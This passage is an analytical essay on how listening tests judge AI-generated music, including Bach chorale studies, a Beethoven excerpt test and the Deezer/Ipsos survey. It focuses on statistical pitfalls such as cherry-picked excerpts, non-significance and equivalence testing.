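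Ariza's remark no longer holds. Listeners identified most of Jukebox's excerpts, and the Moscow trainees usually recognised EMI. *An Order-Complexity Model for Aesthetic Quality Assessment of Symbolic Homophony Music Scores* (2023) reports a more one-sided result. Fifteen volunteers heard ten pairs of randomly sampled pieces, each about 15 seconds long, and labelled one piece in each pair as a composer's and the other as an AI's. They got 274 of 300 labels (91.3%) right, a d′ of about 1.9 if the test is treated as forced choice. This time the experimenters wanted the machine to fail, because their method for scoring beauty assumed that composers' music is more beautiful than the AI's.

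The same experiment illustrates Ariza's point about taste. The volunteers also picked the more beautiful piece in each pair, and 87% of those answers favoured the composer. The two sets of answers agree closely, so the volunteers may have recognised the AI by some telltale sign, or they may have labelled the piece they liked less "AI".

Tests that rely on imitation can also underrate a machine, because a program that wrote something good and new might fail for sounding unlike any existing music. *Towards Evaluation of Autonomously Generated Musical Compositions* cites Ariza for the view that the musical test seems valid only for systems that try to imitate existing works. Loughran and O'Neill go further and ask why a machine's music should have to resemble a human's.

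### Musicians who can set traps

Researchers have since run Turing's conversational test on language models, but in music the closest equivalent to a question is another player's action. The traps in Pachet and Roy's jazz gig work this way. A pianist, a bassist and a drummer improvise without seeing one another, and the machine's designer cannot choose its best response in advance because nobody knows what the drummer will do.

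Pachet and Roy's other proposals vary in how much interaction they need. A system might accompany a bossa nova singer, following the singer's tempo and imitating whichever guitarist the singer names. In a piano-bar version, the tester types requests, such as three minutes of "Autumn Leaves" in bossa nova style. This is close to Ariza's directive test and would be easy to run with generators that accept written instructions. They also suggest having a system busk in the Paris metro, where it would succeed if more passers-by stopped, or gave more money, than for human buskers. The passers-by do not have to guess whether a machine is playing, so the result does not depend on what they believe a machine sounds like.

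Stowell, Robertson and colleagues adapted the Turing test as one way to evaluate live music-making with interactive systems, where measures such as task completion rates capture little. In *Maxine’s Turing Test*, Banerji had improvisers play with a program called Maxine. He was as interested in the musicians as in the program, since their reactions to an unfamiliar partner can reveal what they expect of a human one. Ariza had considered it a defect that these tests measure human judgement, but Banerji treated it as a research opportunity.

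An interactive test still needs a control. People readily attribute human qualities to machines, as they did with ELIZA, a 1960s program that often just rephrased users' statements as questions. A program that repeats its partner's last phrase might seem similarly attentive. A control for the jazz gig could be a recording of a human bassist playing the same tune at the same tempo in another session. If the pianist and drummer mistook the recording for a live partner, their traps would not have tested responsiveness, because a recording cannot respond.

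### When the output is enough

Ariza's argument is strongest against claims about what a system can do, and weaker against claims that concern only the music. A film editor who needs two minutes of strange percussion does not care whether the player could answer questions about it. If audiences can't tell the elephants' recordings from a professional ensemble's, the editor can use the elephants' recordings, and the animals' lack of training doesn't matter. Fixed recordings are the right evidence here because they are what the editor will use. They are also the right evidence for claims of stylistic conformity, which Lerch and colleagues accept that such tests can support.

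There is a respectable argument in aesthetics for judging music this way. The MIT notes cite the "intentional fallacy", the mistake of thinking that one must know an artist's intention to evaluate a work. Anyone who accepts this can reject Soldier's definition and regard the elephants' recordings as music, good or bad, because of how they sound. But the argument is about the value of a work, and it doesn't justify inferring what the work's maker can do. Agres, Forth and Wiggins (2017) draw a related distinction between generative and creative models of music, and complain that researchers rarely evaluate the systems or their products systematically.

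We can still learn something about a system from fixed output if there is enough of it and nobody has picked the best. If listeners mistook hundreds of a program's chorales, drawn at random, for Bach's but weren't fooled by a Markov chain's, the program would have to contain, in some form, regularities of Bach's style that the chain lacks. To find out whether the program could also harmonise a melody a listener had just made up, the listener would have to ask it to.

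## Bach chorales and string quartets before trained and untrained listeners

Bach usually wrote a chorale by taking a hymn tune his congregation knew and composing three voices beneath it. By 2017 two neural networks could do the same with a tune the user supplied, and their designers put the results online for large numbers of people to judge.

The networks in these now-dated tests wrote scores in one narrow style, which were played on a sampled organ or piano. Commercial generators such as Suno now turn a written request into a finished recording with singing. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*, the streaming service Deezer reports that it receives about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly 44% of daily deliveries. The chorale tests don't measure how good that music is. Their method is still useful because they had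 far more listeners than most such tests and recorded each listener's level of musical experience.

### Two web tests of machine-made chorales

*DeepBach* (Hadjeres, Pachet and Nielsen, 2016) describes a network that learned from 352 Bach chorales. It begins with random notes. It then picks one voice and one moment at random and replaces the note there with one that is likely given the notes up to four beats away on either side. After many replacements, the random notes settle into harmony. The user can fix any notes in advance, such as the whole hymn tune.

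Hadjeres and his colleagues had DeepBach and two simpler networks reharmonise 50 chorales. They cut two 12-second extracts from each reharmonisation and from each of Bach's own versions, which gave them 400 extracts, four for each fragment of melody. In the listening test, 1,272 people heard one extract at a time and answered "Bach" or "Computer".

About half the votes on DeepBach's extracts were for Bach, a fooled rate of about 50%. The meaning of that rate depends on how often the same listeners recognised real Bach. If they attributed 60% of the genuine extracts to Bach, d′ would be about 0.25, and at 80% it would be about 0.84. Hadjeres and colleagues show the votes on genuine extracts in a chart without printing the percentages, but they report that listeners with more musical expertise were more accurate.

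The two simpler networks served as a partial negative control. They produced extracts with the same tunes and organ sound as DeepBach's, but only a third of the better one's extracts won a majority of votes for Bach, compared with more than half of DeepBach's. Listeners must therefore have been responding to the harmony. However, every version kept the original tune, so DeepBach had written only three of the four voices. The extracts were also too short to reveal the aimlessness that Hofstadter heard in EMI after twenty or thirty seconds.

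*Automatic Stylistic Composition of Bach Chorales with Deep LSTM* (Liang, Gotham and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of BachBot, a network that chooses each note based on the notes before it. BachBot can fill in missing voices or compose a whole chorale from scratch. Unpaid volunteers, mostly recruited through social media, heard five pairs of complete pieces and tried to pick the one by Bach in each pair. They could replay the music as often as they liked. In total, 2,336 people played every piece and answered all five questions.

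Its best-known result is that only 51% of answers were correct, where guessing would give 50%. This figure covers only the pairs in which BachBot had composed all four voices. The results for other pairs were quite different:

| Experience, as listeners described it | People | Whole chorale by BachBot | Tune only | Alto and tenor | All but the tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (casual listener) | 541 | 46% | 70% | 62% | 65% |
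| Intermediate (plays an instrument) | 1,091 | 52% | 85% | 78% | 66% |
| Advanced (has studied composition) | 454 | 52% | 85% | 74% | 61% |
| Expert (music teacher or researcher) | 150 | 61% | 92% | 79% | 72% |

The percentages are correct answers. The numbers of people add up to 2,236, a hundred fewer than the article's total.

When BachBot wrote the three voices below a given tune, the same task DeepBach had, 65% of all answers were correct, a d′ of about 0.54. The share was 82% when BachBot wrote only the tune and 39% when it wrote only the bass, so listeners more often took the version with the machine's bass for the original.

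People spotted one machine-made voice more easily than four, which seems odd. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to their method of filling in voices, which took the single most probable note at each step without looking ahead. They also suggest that listeners may prefer a piece that comes entirely from one source. The comparison also changed. When BachBot filled in missing voices, people heard two versions of the same chorale, so any difference stood out. A whole chorale by BachBot had no matching original, so it was paired with a randomly chosen Bach chorale. The 51% therefore reflects a harder comparison, and perhaps better music as well.

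### Able listeners inside an average

The 51% comes from 446 correct answers out of 874. Two such pairs for each participant would have produced 4,672, and the article does not explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47.7% to 54.3%, which rules out an average much above chance and so is much stronger evidence than a non-significant result from a handful of trials. Liang and his colleagues concluded that generating stylistically successful Bach chorales was more of a closed problem than an open one.

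An average near chance does not mean that everyone was guessing, however. Suppose 10% of listeners can pick out the Bach 95% of the time and the other 90% guess. The average is

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 50% = 54.5%

Even if one listener in ten were almost always right, a report would probably say that people did barely better than a coin toss. Based on the top of its confidence interval, BachBot's result is compatible with up to about 9.6% of the answers coming from listeners this good.

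BachBot's experts may have included some listeners who could hear the difference, since they were right 61% of the time on whole chorales. They were only about 7% of the participants, so their score raised the overall average by less than one percentage point. The article does not report how many of the 874 answers came from experts. If they answered in proportion to their numbers, they gave about 59, and the confidence interval for their accuracy would run from roughly 49% to 73%. The estimate for the people most likely to hear a difference is therefore much less precise than the headline figure, which is based on thousands of participants.

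Liang and his colleagues cite an earlier study by Tom Collins and others that looked at individual listeners. In it, 25 people with an average of 8.56 years of formal musical training judged the output of a Markov-chain system. Only five did significantly better than chance, but some of those five could almost certainly hear the difference. If all 25 had been guessing, one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, and five or more would pass less than 1% of the time.

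An experimenter can look for such people by giving each listener several trials and counting high scores. Suppose 1,000 people each judge five pairs. If everyone guesses, about 31 will get all five right. If 100 of them are right 95% of the time and the rest guess, about 105 will. If all 1,000 share the same weak ability and are right 54.5% of the time, about 48 will. The last two groups have the same average, so the experimenter can distinguish them only by the spread of individual scores. A second round of pairs for the high scorers would then separate those with real ability from those who guessed well by chance.

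Whether the minority matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants background music for a shop can reasonably go by the average customer. But a single listener who reliably hears something wrong in the harmony is enough to refute the claim that the machine has mastered Bach's style.

### Several kinds of expertise

Researchers don't know whom to ask when they want listeners who can tell human music from machine music, because musical expertise covers several abilities that need not go together. A professional rock drummer has played for years but may never have listened closely to a chorale. Someone who has studied harmony knows rules such as the ban on parallel octaves, which DeepBach sometimes broke. A church chorister may know how Bach's chorales sound without being able to name any rules of harmony. Recognizing the mistakes typical of machine-made music is a separate skill, which none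 of these people necessarily has.

Each web test reduced all this to one scale. DeepBach's listeners chose among "I seldom listen to classical music" (261 people), "Music lover or musician" (646), and student of composition or professional musician (365). The drummer would be in the top group and the chorister in the middle one. BachBot's scale ran from casual listening through playing and formal study to a musical profession. Neither scale measured familiarity with Bach or with computer music.

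In *Generating Music with Data*, Ferreira, Limongi and Fávero (2023) asked 117 participants separate questions about their listening habits, musical training and self-rated sensitivity to music. The participants also heard five piano excerpts, one by a human composer and four by different neural networks, and said whether a human or a computer had made each. The researchers concluded that people with more musical experience were better at identifying the source.

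Their detailed results only partly support the conclusion. Accuracy rose with self-rated sensitivity, and musicians who knew some theory beat people with no musical experience. But the 15 occasional listeners to classical music beat the 54 frequent listeners, and the 45 people with no musical experience beat the 26 musicians who knew no theory. The groups were small and the article reports no significance tests, so any of these differences may be chance, including those that fit the conclusion.

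Response bias is another problem, because four of the five excerpts were machine-made. A listener who answered "computer" every time would have scored 80%. Among listeners who hear no difference, one who says "computer" 60% of the time scores 56% on average, while one who says it 40% of the time scores 44%. Trained musicians could therefore have scored higher simply because they were more inclined to answer "computer". Separate hit and false-alarm rates for each group would show whether this was the case, but with only one human excerpt, the false-alarm rate would depend entirely on how that excerpt sounded.

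Recruiting volunteers on the web makes expertise even harder to measure. People who follow a link to a test of computer-composed Bach are probably more curious about music or computers than most, and they rate their own experience. Suppose half of the self-described experts really know the style and are right 80% of the time, while the other half guess. The group will average 65%, so the results will understate how much expertise helps.

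Xiong and colleagues recommend a panel in which musical knowledge is evenly distributed, from amateurs to experts in composition. That would give the experts more weight, but averaging over the whole panel could still hide their results. Testing listeners' relevant knowledge beforehand would be more direct, for example by asking them to tell Bach's chorales from those of his contemporaries. Researchers could also play labelled machine examples first and see how quickly people learn to recognise the machine's music. Later tests with Suno songs and with a Beethoven excerpt have also compared listeners by expertise.

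Even experts miss some of the differences between Bach's chorales and those of a neural network. *Bach or Mock?* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a function that grades chorales on musical features, and this function outperformed human experts at telling the two apart.

### Trained listeners who gave ratings

A group at the University of York used trained listeners and did not ask them to guess the source of each piece. In *A Good Algorithm Does Not Steal*, Yin, Reuben and colleagues (2021) had criticised research on music generation for paying too little attention to originality. In 2023 the same four researchers published a listening study comparing neural networks with an older kind of system. They recruited 50 people, many through mailing lists for music students and music theorists, and discarded the answers of nine who had gone too fast to have heard everything. The remaining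 41 had a median of 13 years of musical training.

Each person heard 40 excerpts lasting 20 to 30 seconds. The target style was string quartets by Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven for 24 excerpts and classical piano improvisation for the other 16. A sampled piano played the quartet-style excerpts. Participants knew that machines had made some of the music. They rated every excerpt from 1 to 7 for stylistic success, aesthetic pleasure, repetition, melody, harmony and rhythm. Each system supplied 25 excerpts for each style it could handle. Nobody picked these by ear, but software removed those with endless repeated notes, long silences or too much copied material.

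Human music scored higher than every system's on all six scales. For the quartets, the York group also included string music by Vivaldi and Brahms, from before and after the quartets' period. Listeners rated it slightly below the real quartets but above the machines' music, so failing to match the period's style does not fully explain the machines' lower ratings.

The best neural networks trained for the study did no better on the quartets than MAIA Markov, a Markov-chain program that also imposes a plan of repeated bars. The York group used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference", so they could report evidence that the systems performed equally well. For stylistic success, the ratings of MAIA Markov and Music Transformer, a network designed at Google, were about 5.6 times as likely if the two did not differ than if they did. That is moderate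 evidence, and the exact figure depends on how large a difference one expected beforehand.

This comparison calls for caution, partly because Collins, one of the four researchers, had helped create MAIA Markov. The networks had also learned the quartet style from only 64 movements. In the same study, excerpts from Google's own version of Music Transformer, which had learned from more than 10,000 hours of piano recordings, scored far higher than excerpts from the version the York group had trained. The older method may therefore have matched the networks only because they had so little music to learn from. All these networks are also several years old, so the gap the study found between their music and human music does not show that today's systems have one.

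Rating a piece on several scales can show where it falls short, but not who or what the listener thinks made it. A listener may give an excerpt low marks and still think a person wrote it, perhaps a weak student, or may admire an excerpt but recognise the machine by a small mannerism. A gap in ratings between human and machine excerpts is therefore not a detection rate. The nearest equivalent would be the share of random human-machine pairs in which a listener gave the human excerpt the higher mark.

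The two measures still often move together. Ferreira and colleagues also asked listeners to rate how musical each excerpt was. The excerpt from MuseNet, an OpenAI network, was rated more musical and judged human slightly more often than the human one. Listeners may have heard the same qualities in both tasks, or assumed that whatever they liked must be human, as Ariza feared. With only one excerpt from each source, the result could also come from an unusually good MuseNet piece or a dull passage of human music.

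The York listeners' marks did not vary with their years of training, but nearly all the listeners had a good deal of training. The group acknowledged that a wider range of people might have shown a relationship, so the result does not contradict the web tests.

### Copying as a way to pass

A program that played back a little-known Bach chorale would pass any of these tests without composing anything, because listeners would attribute its output to Bach exactly as often as they attribute Bach's own music to him. Copying a few bars at a time also helps a program pass, and listeners can detect it only if they know the original. Some of the York participants recognised "Carol of the Bells" in an excerpt from Google's Music Transformer. Collins and others had earlier compared twenty bars by one of Cope's programs with a piece by Chopin and found that 63% of the notes coincided in pitch and rhythm.

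Hadjeres and his colleagues write that DeepBach reharmonises melodies "without plagiarism", but they report no check for it, and their training procedure may have allowed it. They transposed the 352 chorales into every key that suited the voices, which gave 2,503 versions, about seven of each. They then set aside 20% of the collection and took the test melodies from it. If they split the versions at random after transposing, as their description suggests, almost every test chorale had a copy in another key in the training data. DeepBach could then have reproduced some of Bach's own harmonies. Anyone with the scores could check by counting how many of DeepBach's notes match Bach's under the same melody.

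The York group's originality report is a general version of such a count. It turns each note into a point, with its starting time on one axis and its pitch on the other. To compare two excerpts, a program slides one set of points over the other to the position where the most points coincide, and divides the number of matches by the number of notes in the larger excerpt. It repeats this for every excerpt in the training music and keeps the closest match:

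originality = 1 − highest similarity found

Measured similarity depends heavily on the length of the excerpt. In one of the group's examples, a bar of Mozart and a bar of Haydn share 15 of 19 notes, a similarity of 0.79. With two-bar excerpts, the match falls to 18 of 52, or 0.35. Composers of the same period used many of the same short figures, so some overlap is normal, and the report therefore begins with a baseline from human music. When four-bar excerpts from string quartets were compared with other quartets in the collection, their average originality was 0.699 (95% confidence interval 0.672 to 0.725).

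MAIA Markov's average stayed within that interval, while Music Transformer's fell below it. Music Transformer also copied more exactly the longer it trained. When a standard rule would have stopped training, its worst match had an originality of 48.8%, and most matches below 50% were only repeated notes, which are common in real quartets. Much later in training, one passage had an originality of 9.9% because it closely followed a Beethoven quartet. The count doesn't distinguish repeated notes from distinctive themes, so someone still has to look at the matches.

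For the listening study, the group removed any quartet excerpt whose originality fell below the bottom of the baseline interval. They report that this filter removed 56% of the excerpts from Music Transformer, 44% of those from MusicVAE, another network, and none from MAIA Markov. Elsewhere in the same article, they give a removal rate of only 5% to 10% for their filters. Without the filter, listeners might have credited the networks with phrases by Haydn or Beethoven.

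The cutoff was very strict, though, because the interval describes uncertainty about the average, and individual excerpts vary much more. The interval's width implies a standard deviation of about 0.096 among the 50 human excerpts. If their scores follow a normal curve, the filter would reject nearly four in ten as copies for scoring below 0.672. A cutoff of about 0.54 would reject only 5% of them.

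## One Beethoven excerpt against one machine excerpt

A much smaller test than BachBot's led to a bolder conclusion. In *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias*, Seo (2026) trained a neural network on themes from Beethoven's 32 piano sonatas. Then 53 people heard one excerpt by Beethoven and one by the network and said which a human had composed. Twenty-one chose Beethoven's, 30 chose the network's, and two were unsure. The 20 listeners with at least 11 years of formal musical education, whom Seo calls experts, split nine to nine, with two unsure.

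Seo concludes that the network's music is "indistinguishable from Beethoven in this context", and that the experts' even split strongly suggests the same for trained musicians. The monograph's final chapter goes further and cites the result as a sign that the network captures the nuances of Beethoven's style.

Both unsure listeners were experts, so the other 33 people chose the machine's excerpt by 21 to 12 and accounted for the whole lean towards the machine.

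### How Seo chose and prepared the excerpts

Most of the study compared two versions of the network. The new version represents each note by adding a code for its pitch to a code for the hand that plays it, while the plain version stores every combination separately. Participants rated six pairs of 18-second excerpts, one from each version, before the Beethoven question.

According to an appendix, the machine's excerpt for that question was "selected to showcase the model's peak capability". Seo generated it with settings that made less probable notes more likely than in the earlier excerpts, and left the random seed unspecified. The appendix doesn't state how many candidates there were, though Seo analysed 199 outputs from each version elsewhere in the monograph. Like the pieces Cope chose, the excerpt doesn't show what the program typically produces.

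The Beethoven excerpt came from the slow movement of Sonata No. 16. The appendix gives two conflicting ranges, bars 98 to 116 and bar 97 to the sixth beat of bar 102, so the excerpt's length is unclear. Seo converted the score with the same software that prepares the network's training data, and played both excerpts on the same virtual piano at 110 beats per minute. This is a strength of the test, because listeners could not identify the machine excerpt by differences in sound quality.

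However, the network's vocabulary covers only the pitch, hand and timing of notes, so the conversion presumably removed Beethoven's loudness and pedal markings. The tempo is also odd for a movement marked *Adagio grazioso*. If a beat means a quarter note, the music ran about twice as fast as pianists usually play it. Listeners were therefore comparing the machine's excerpt with a rather mechanical rendition of Beethoven.

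The order of the excerpts may have mattered too. The appendix lists Beethoven as Sample X and the machine as Sample Y, with no sign that Seo swapped them for some listeners. If everyone heard X first, a slight tendency to choose the second excerpt could explain why listeners leaned towards the machine.

Participants had more chance to learn how this machine sounds than listeners in most such tests, which put the machine at a disadvantage. They had just heard a dozen excerpts by the two versions of the network, and one copy of the consent form mentions AI-generated music.

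### What p = 0.26 means

Seo left out the two unsure answers, compared the 21–30 split with a coin toss and got p = 0.26. If 51 people guessed at random, a split at least this uneven would occur 26% of the time. Guessing could therefore explain the result, but so could other things. The split is about 1.5 times as likely if 35% of such listeners would choose the Beethoven as it is if 50% would. At 35%, listeners would be hearing a difference that misled most of them, as with Suno's calm song.

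A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the data. For 21 correct answers out of 51, the interval is about 28% to 56%. For the experts' nine out of 18, it is about 26% to 74%. With so few experts, an even split is compatible with a true success rate of nearly three in four.

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists. With 51 listeners, a result significantly above chance requires at least 33 correct answers. If the true rate of correct answers were 60%, a d′ of about 0.36 in forced choice, the study would reach that number about 30% of the time. It would need roughly 200 listeners for 80% power. The 18 experts would need at least 14 correct answers, and they would reach that number only about half the time if their true rate were 75%.

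Low power is a reason to distrust a non-significant result, but after the data are collected, the confidence interval is more informative. The interval for all 51 listeners has an upper limit of 56%, so the study gives some evidence that similar listeners would not usually pick out the Beethoven in this pair. The experts' answers provide very little evidence either way.

Lerch and colleagues criticise musical Turing tests for using statistics designed to find a difference when the experimenter hopes to find none. With only five listeners, even five correct answers would give p = 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the machine could not fail. The same mistake is common in psychology. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles. They estimated that researchers misread a non-significant finding as showing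 no effect in 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed one.

### Testing for equivalence

No test can show that a difference is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that it is smaller than some stated margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, traces the method to drug research, where researchers may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. For a listening test, it works like this:

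1. Choose the largest departure from chance that is too small to matter. A margin of five percentage points, for example, makes any true accuracy between 45% and 55% equivalent to chance.
2. Suppose that the true accuracy is 55% or more, and test whether the observed score is too low for that to be plausible.
3. Suppose that the true accuracy is 45% or less, and test whether the observed score is too high for that.
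4. Conclude that accuracy is within the margin only if both tests are significant at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%.

For Seo's 51 listeners, the 90% interval runs from about 29% to 54%. The test in step 2 is significant (p = 0.03), but the one in step 3 is not (p = 0.75). The data are therefore evidence against the hypothesis that listeners usually recognise Beethoven, but not against the hypothesis that they usually mistake the machine for him.

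Whether that second possibility matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the excerpt can pass as human, step 2 is enough, because the claim still holds if listeners find the machine excerpt more human than Beethoven's. A claim that the two are "indistinguishable" requires both steps. Seo did not plan either test, so a p-value of 0.03 calculated afterwards deserves less weight than one from a planned analysis.

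The number of judgements needed for a margin of five points is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 857

or roughly 860. The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and the 1.282 from wanting an 80% chance of success in both tests together. The 0.25 is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer when accuracy is 50%, and 0.05 is the margin. The calculation assumes that the true accuracy is exactly 50% and that the judgements are independent. A true accuracy of 52% would require more.

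With 51 judgements, a study has 80% power to show equivalence to chance only if the margin is about 20 points or wider. A 20-point margin treats any accuracy between 30% and 70% as equivalent to chance, although a group that is right 70% of the time plainly hears a difference. Seo's result narrowly misses even this wide margin. BachBot's 874 answers on whole chorales have a 90% interval of about 48% to 54%, which is within the five-point margin if the answers were independent.

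Choosing the margin takes judgement. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking what size of difference would change a decision or still support a theory. A shop choosing background music might tolerate a difference of ten points, which would take about 214 judgements to test. A claim about mastering Beethoven's style should probably face a smaller margin. Tomek and colleagues want researchers to state and defend the margin so that others can dispute it. In one of their examples, which is much like Seo's result, two small groups' heart rates do not differ significantly (p = 0.28) but are not shown to be equivalent within three beats per minute either. They call such data inconclusive.

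A large study can also find a difference and show that it is negligible. Chang and Jing came close to this. Across 1,278 answers, they found a significant association between a melody's true source and the listeners' answers, but its strength was only 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. They set no margin for what counts as negligible, so readers have to decide whether that is small enough to ignore.

### More listeners or more pairs

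Even 860 listeners would settle the matter only for this pair of excerpts. Seo's claim is about the music the network generates, and some of its excerpts will be easier to recognise than others, as will some passages of Beethoven. The result for one pair is therefore subject to error from both the limited number of listeners and the choice of pair.

If *m* randomly chosen pairs each go to *n* different listeners, the variance of the average score is

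τ²/*m* + σ²/(*mn*)

where τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy from pair to pair, and σ² is the average variance of a single answer within a pair. Adding listeners shrinks only the second term. Suppose that true accuracy for a system averages 60% and has a standard deviation of 15 points across pairs:

| Pairs | Listeners per pair | Standard error for the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 16 points |
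| 1 | 5,000 | 15 points |
| 51 | 1 | 7 points |

Adding nearly five thousand listeners improves the estimate by about one point, while giving each of the original 51 listeners a different pair of excerpts more than halves the error without adding listening time. If the variation between pairs stayed the same, a test would need at least 77 pairs to have an 80% probability of showing that a system's average is within five points of chance, even with unlimited listeners.

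The 15-point figure is an assumption, but it isn't unreasonably large. Accuracy on the two Suno pairs differed by 43 points among the same listeners, and Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri warn that other prompts and songs could have produced completely different results.

Psychologists call this mistake the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate it with a brain region that responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". A standard analysis supports a claim about those six words, but not the claim a researcher would like to make, that the region responds more to nouns than to verbs. In their simulations, the standard analysis exaggerated the evidence most when there were many participants and few stimuli. The problem disappears if every participant gets a unique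 set of stimuli.

People who test language models face the same choice. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Estimates of accuracy on the wider range are less certain, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider range.

### Five prompts, very different results

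Seo's comparison of the two versions of the network shows how much the choice of excerpt can matter. Each version produced one excerpt for each prompt, a short passage derived from a Beethoven sonata, and the 53 participants rated every excerpt from 1 to 7 for style, flow and texture. The sixth pair repeated the third to check attention, so Seo averaged the ratings for those two pairs, leaving five prompts.

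On style, the new version beat the plain one by 0.85 points on the first prompt, 1.45 on the second and 0.66 on the fifth, and tied on the fourth. On the third, the repeated prompt, it lost by 1.61 points on style and by nearly as much on flow and texture. Seo attributes this loss to unstable rhythm. All the style differences except the tie were significant (p < 0.001), so the new version would have looked clearly better in a study that used only the second prompt and clearly worse in one that used only the third.

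The ratings give no good evidence that listeners would prefer the new version's style on other prompts, although Seo counts three wins out of five as a success. The new version's average advantage in style is 0.28 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +1.7 if the five prompts are treated as a sample of all the prompts Seo might have used. Recruiting more participants would hardly narrow that interval.

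On the first prompt and the repeated one, participants' overall preferences leaned towards the version they had rated lower. Seo judged the preference question unreliable and relied on the ratings. Mixed-up labels in the analysis could produce the same pattern, so the original answers are worth checking.

### The case for a narrower claim

Seo's listening test shows that the network, with a curator's help, produced at least one passage that many listeners, including some with long musical training, took for human work when they heard it beside a plain rendering of Beethoven. This is useful evidence for anyone who doubts that a network trained on so little music could do this even once. A person could therefore probably use the network to find other convincing passages, though nobody knows how long the search would take.

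The result doesn't show that the new design helped, because Seo never tested the plain version against Beethoven. Seo could have searched the plain version's outputs just as carefully and played the best one to a second group of listeners. If they had also failed to pick out the Beethoven, the most likely explanation for the machine's success would be the search or the mechanical playing, rather than the change to the network.

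## The Deezer and Ipsos survey in which 97% of people failed

In October 2025, the market research company Ipsos ran an online survey of 9,000 people aged 18 to 65 for the streaming service Deezer. The survey began with a blind listening test of three tracks, two made entirely by AI and one by humans. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of the participants had failed, and news outlets have repeated the figure.

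The participants lived in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, and Ipsos used quotas to match each country's population. This made them a much better sample of ordinary listeners than the volunteers who followed a link to DeepBach or BachBot. But the sample of music was tiny. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three tracks were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. If accuracy varies from song to song with a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the example for Seo's test, three tracks leave a standard error of about nine points in any estimate for this kind of music, however many people listen.

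### A fail for a single mistake

In *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* (The Verge, November 2025), Terrence O'Brien explained that participants had to say which tracks, if any, were completely AI-generated, and that anyone who got even one track wrong failed. A person who got two of three tracks right therefore counts among the 97% who, according to Deezer, "couldn't tell the difference".

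The pass rate expected from guessing depends on the answer options, which neither Deezer's announcement nor O'Brien's article lists. If participants had to call each track either AI or human, someone guessing would pass 12.5% of the time. If they could also answer "don't know", and Ipsos counted that as a mistake, someone picking at random among the three answers would pass 1/27 of the time, or 3.7%. The listening test may have allowed "don't know", since another question in the survey did allow uncertainty: 25% of streaming users were unsure whether their service had ever recommended fully AI-generated music to them.

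The conclusion depends on whether participants had two or three possible answers per track. About 270 of the 9,000 participants passed. With two answers, guessing would have produced about 1,125 passes, so participants did far worse than chance, and something must have steered them towards wrong answers. With three answers, guessing would have produced about 333 passes, which is close to the actual result, since a fail rate that rounds to 97% allows up to 315 passes.

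All-or-nothing scoring also hides ability. A listener who is right on 70% of tracks would fail a one-track test 30% of the time, a three-track test 66% of the time and a twelve-track test 99% of the time. Adding tracks normally measures listeners' ability more precisely, but under this rule it also raises the failure rate.

Strict scoring is useful because it makes passing by luck less likely. A listener with a 95% chance of labelling each track correctly would get all three right, and so pass, 86% of the time. Only 3% of participants passed, so no more than about 3.5% can have been that good. By the same reasoning, no more than about 9% can have had a 70% chance on every track. The survey is therefore good evidence that few people could reliably label all three.

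### Different ways to reach 3%

That still doesn't establish what the other participants heard. The table shows three hypothetical groups of listeners that would each have a pass rate of about 3% if each person's answers were independent.

| What the listeners do | Right on machine track A | Right on machine track B | Right on the human track | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random among "AI", "human" and "don't know" | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.7% |
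| Hear no difference and answer "AI" 19% of the time | 19% | 19% | 81% | 2.9% |
| Recognise two tracks fairly well, but nearly all miss track B | 70% | 6% | 70% | 2.9% |

The second group is plausible because most people expect music to come from humans. A participant who suspected only one track of being machine-made could not pass, because two were. The third group can hear quite a lot, but one misleading track is enough to make almost everyone fail.

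It is hard to tell from a 3% pass rate how many answers were right. The share could be anywhere from 3%, if everyone who failed got all three tracks wrong, to 68%, if each of them missed just one.

O'Brien found a hint that one of the tracks was misleading. Deezer sent him the three recordings, and he played them to ten people with the same prompt. Only one person labelled all three correctly, but 43% of the individual answers were right, which fits 13 out of 30. Even if the 30 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 25% to 63%, so the experiment can't show whether people do better or worse than a coin toss on these tracks.

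The ten people's comments to O'Brien are more informative. Several thought that one song was so terrible and so obviously AI that it had to be a trap, so they answered that it was real. O'Brien doesn't identify the song. If it was one of the machine tracks, these listeners recognized it as AI but answered wrong because they were trying to outwit the experimenter. If it was the Juicy Lucy recording, they mistook a human recording for AI and answered correctly only because they suspected a trap.

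Separate results for each track would narrow down the explanations. Low scores on both machine tracks and a high score on the human one would suggest that listeners tend to answer "human", while a single very low score would suggest that one track was misleading. But three tracks could not show what caused the pattern. The only human recording was a 55-year-old rock record, so nobody could tell whether listeners were generally inclined to call music human or were responding to the sound of that record. It would also be unclear whether a machine track that fooled 94% of listeners was typical of the generator or an exception. Answering these questions would take dozens of tracks, including human recordings from several periods.

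### How the figure changed as people repeated it

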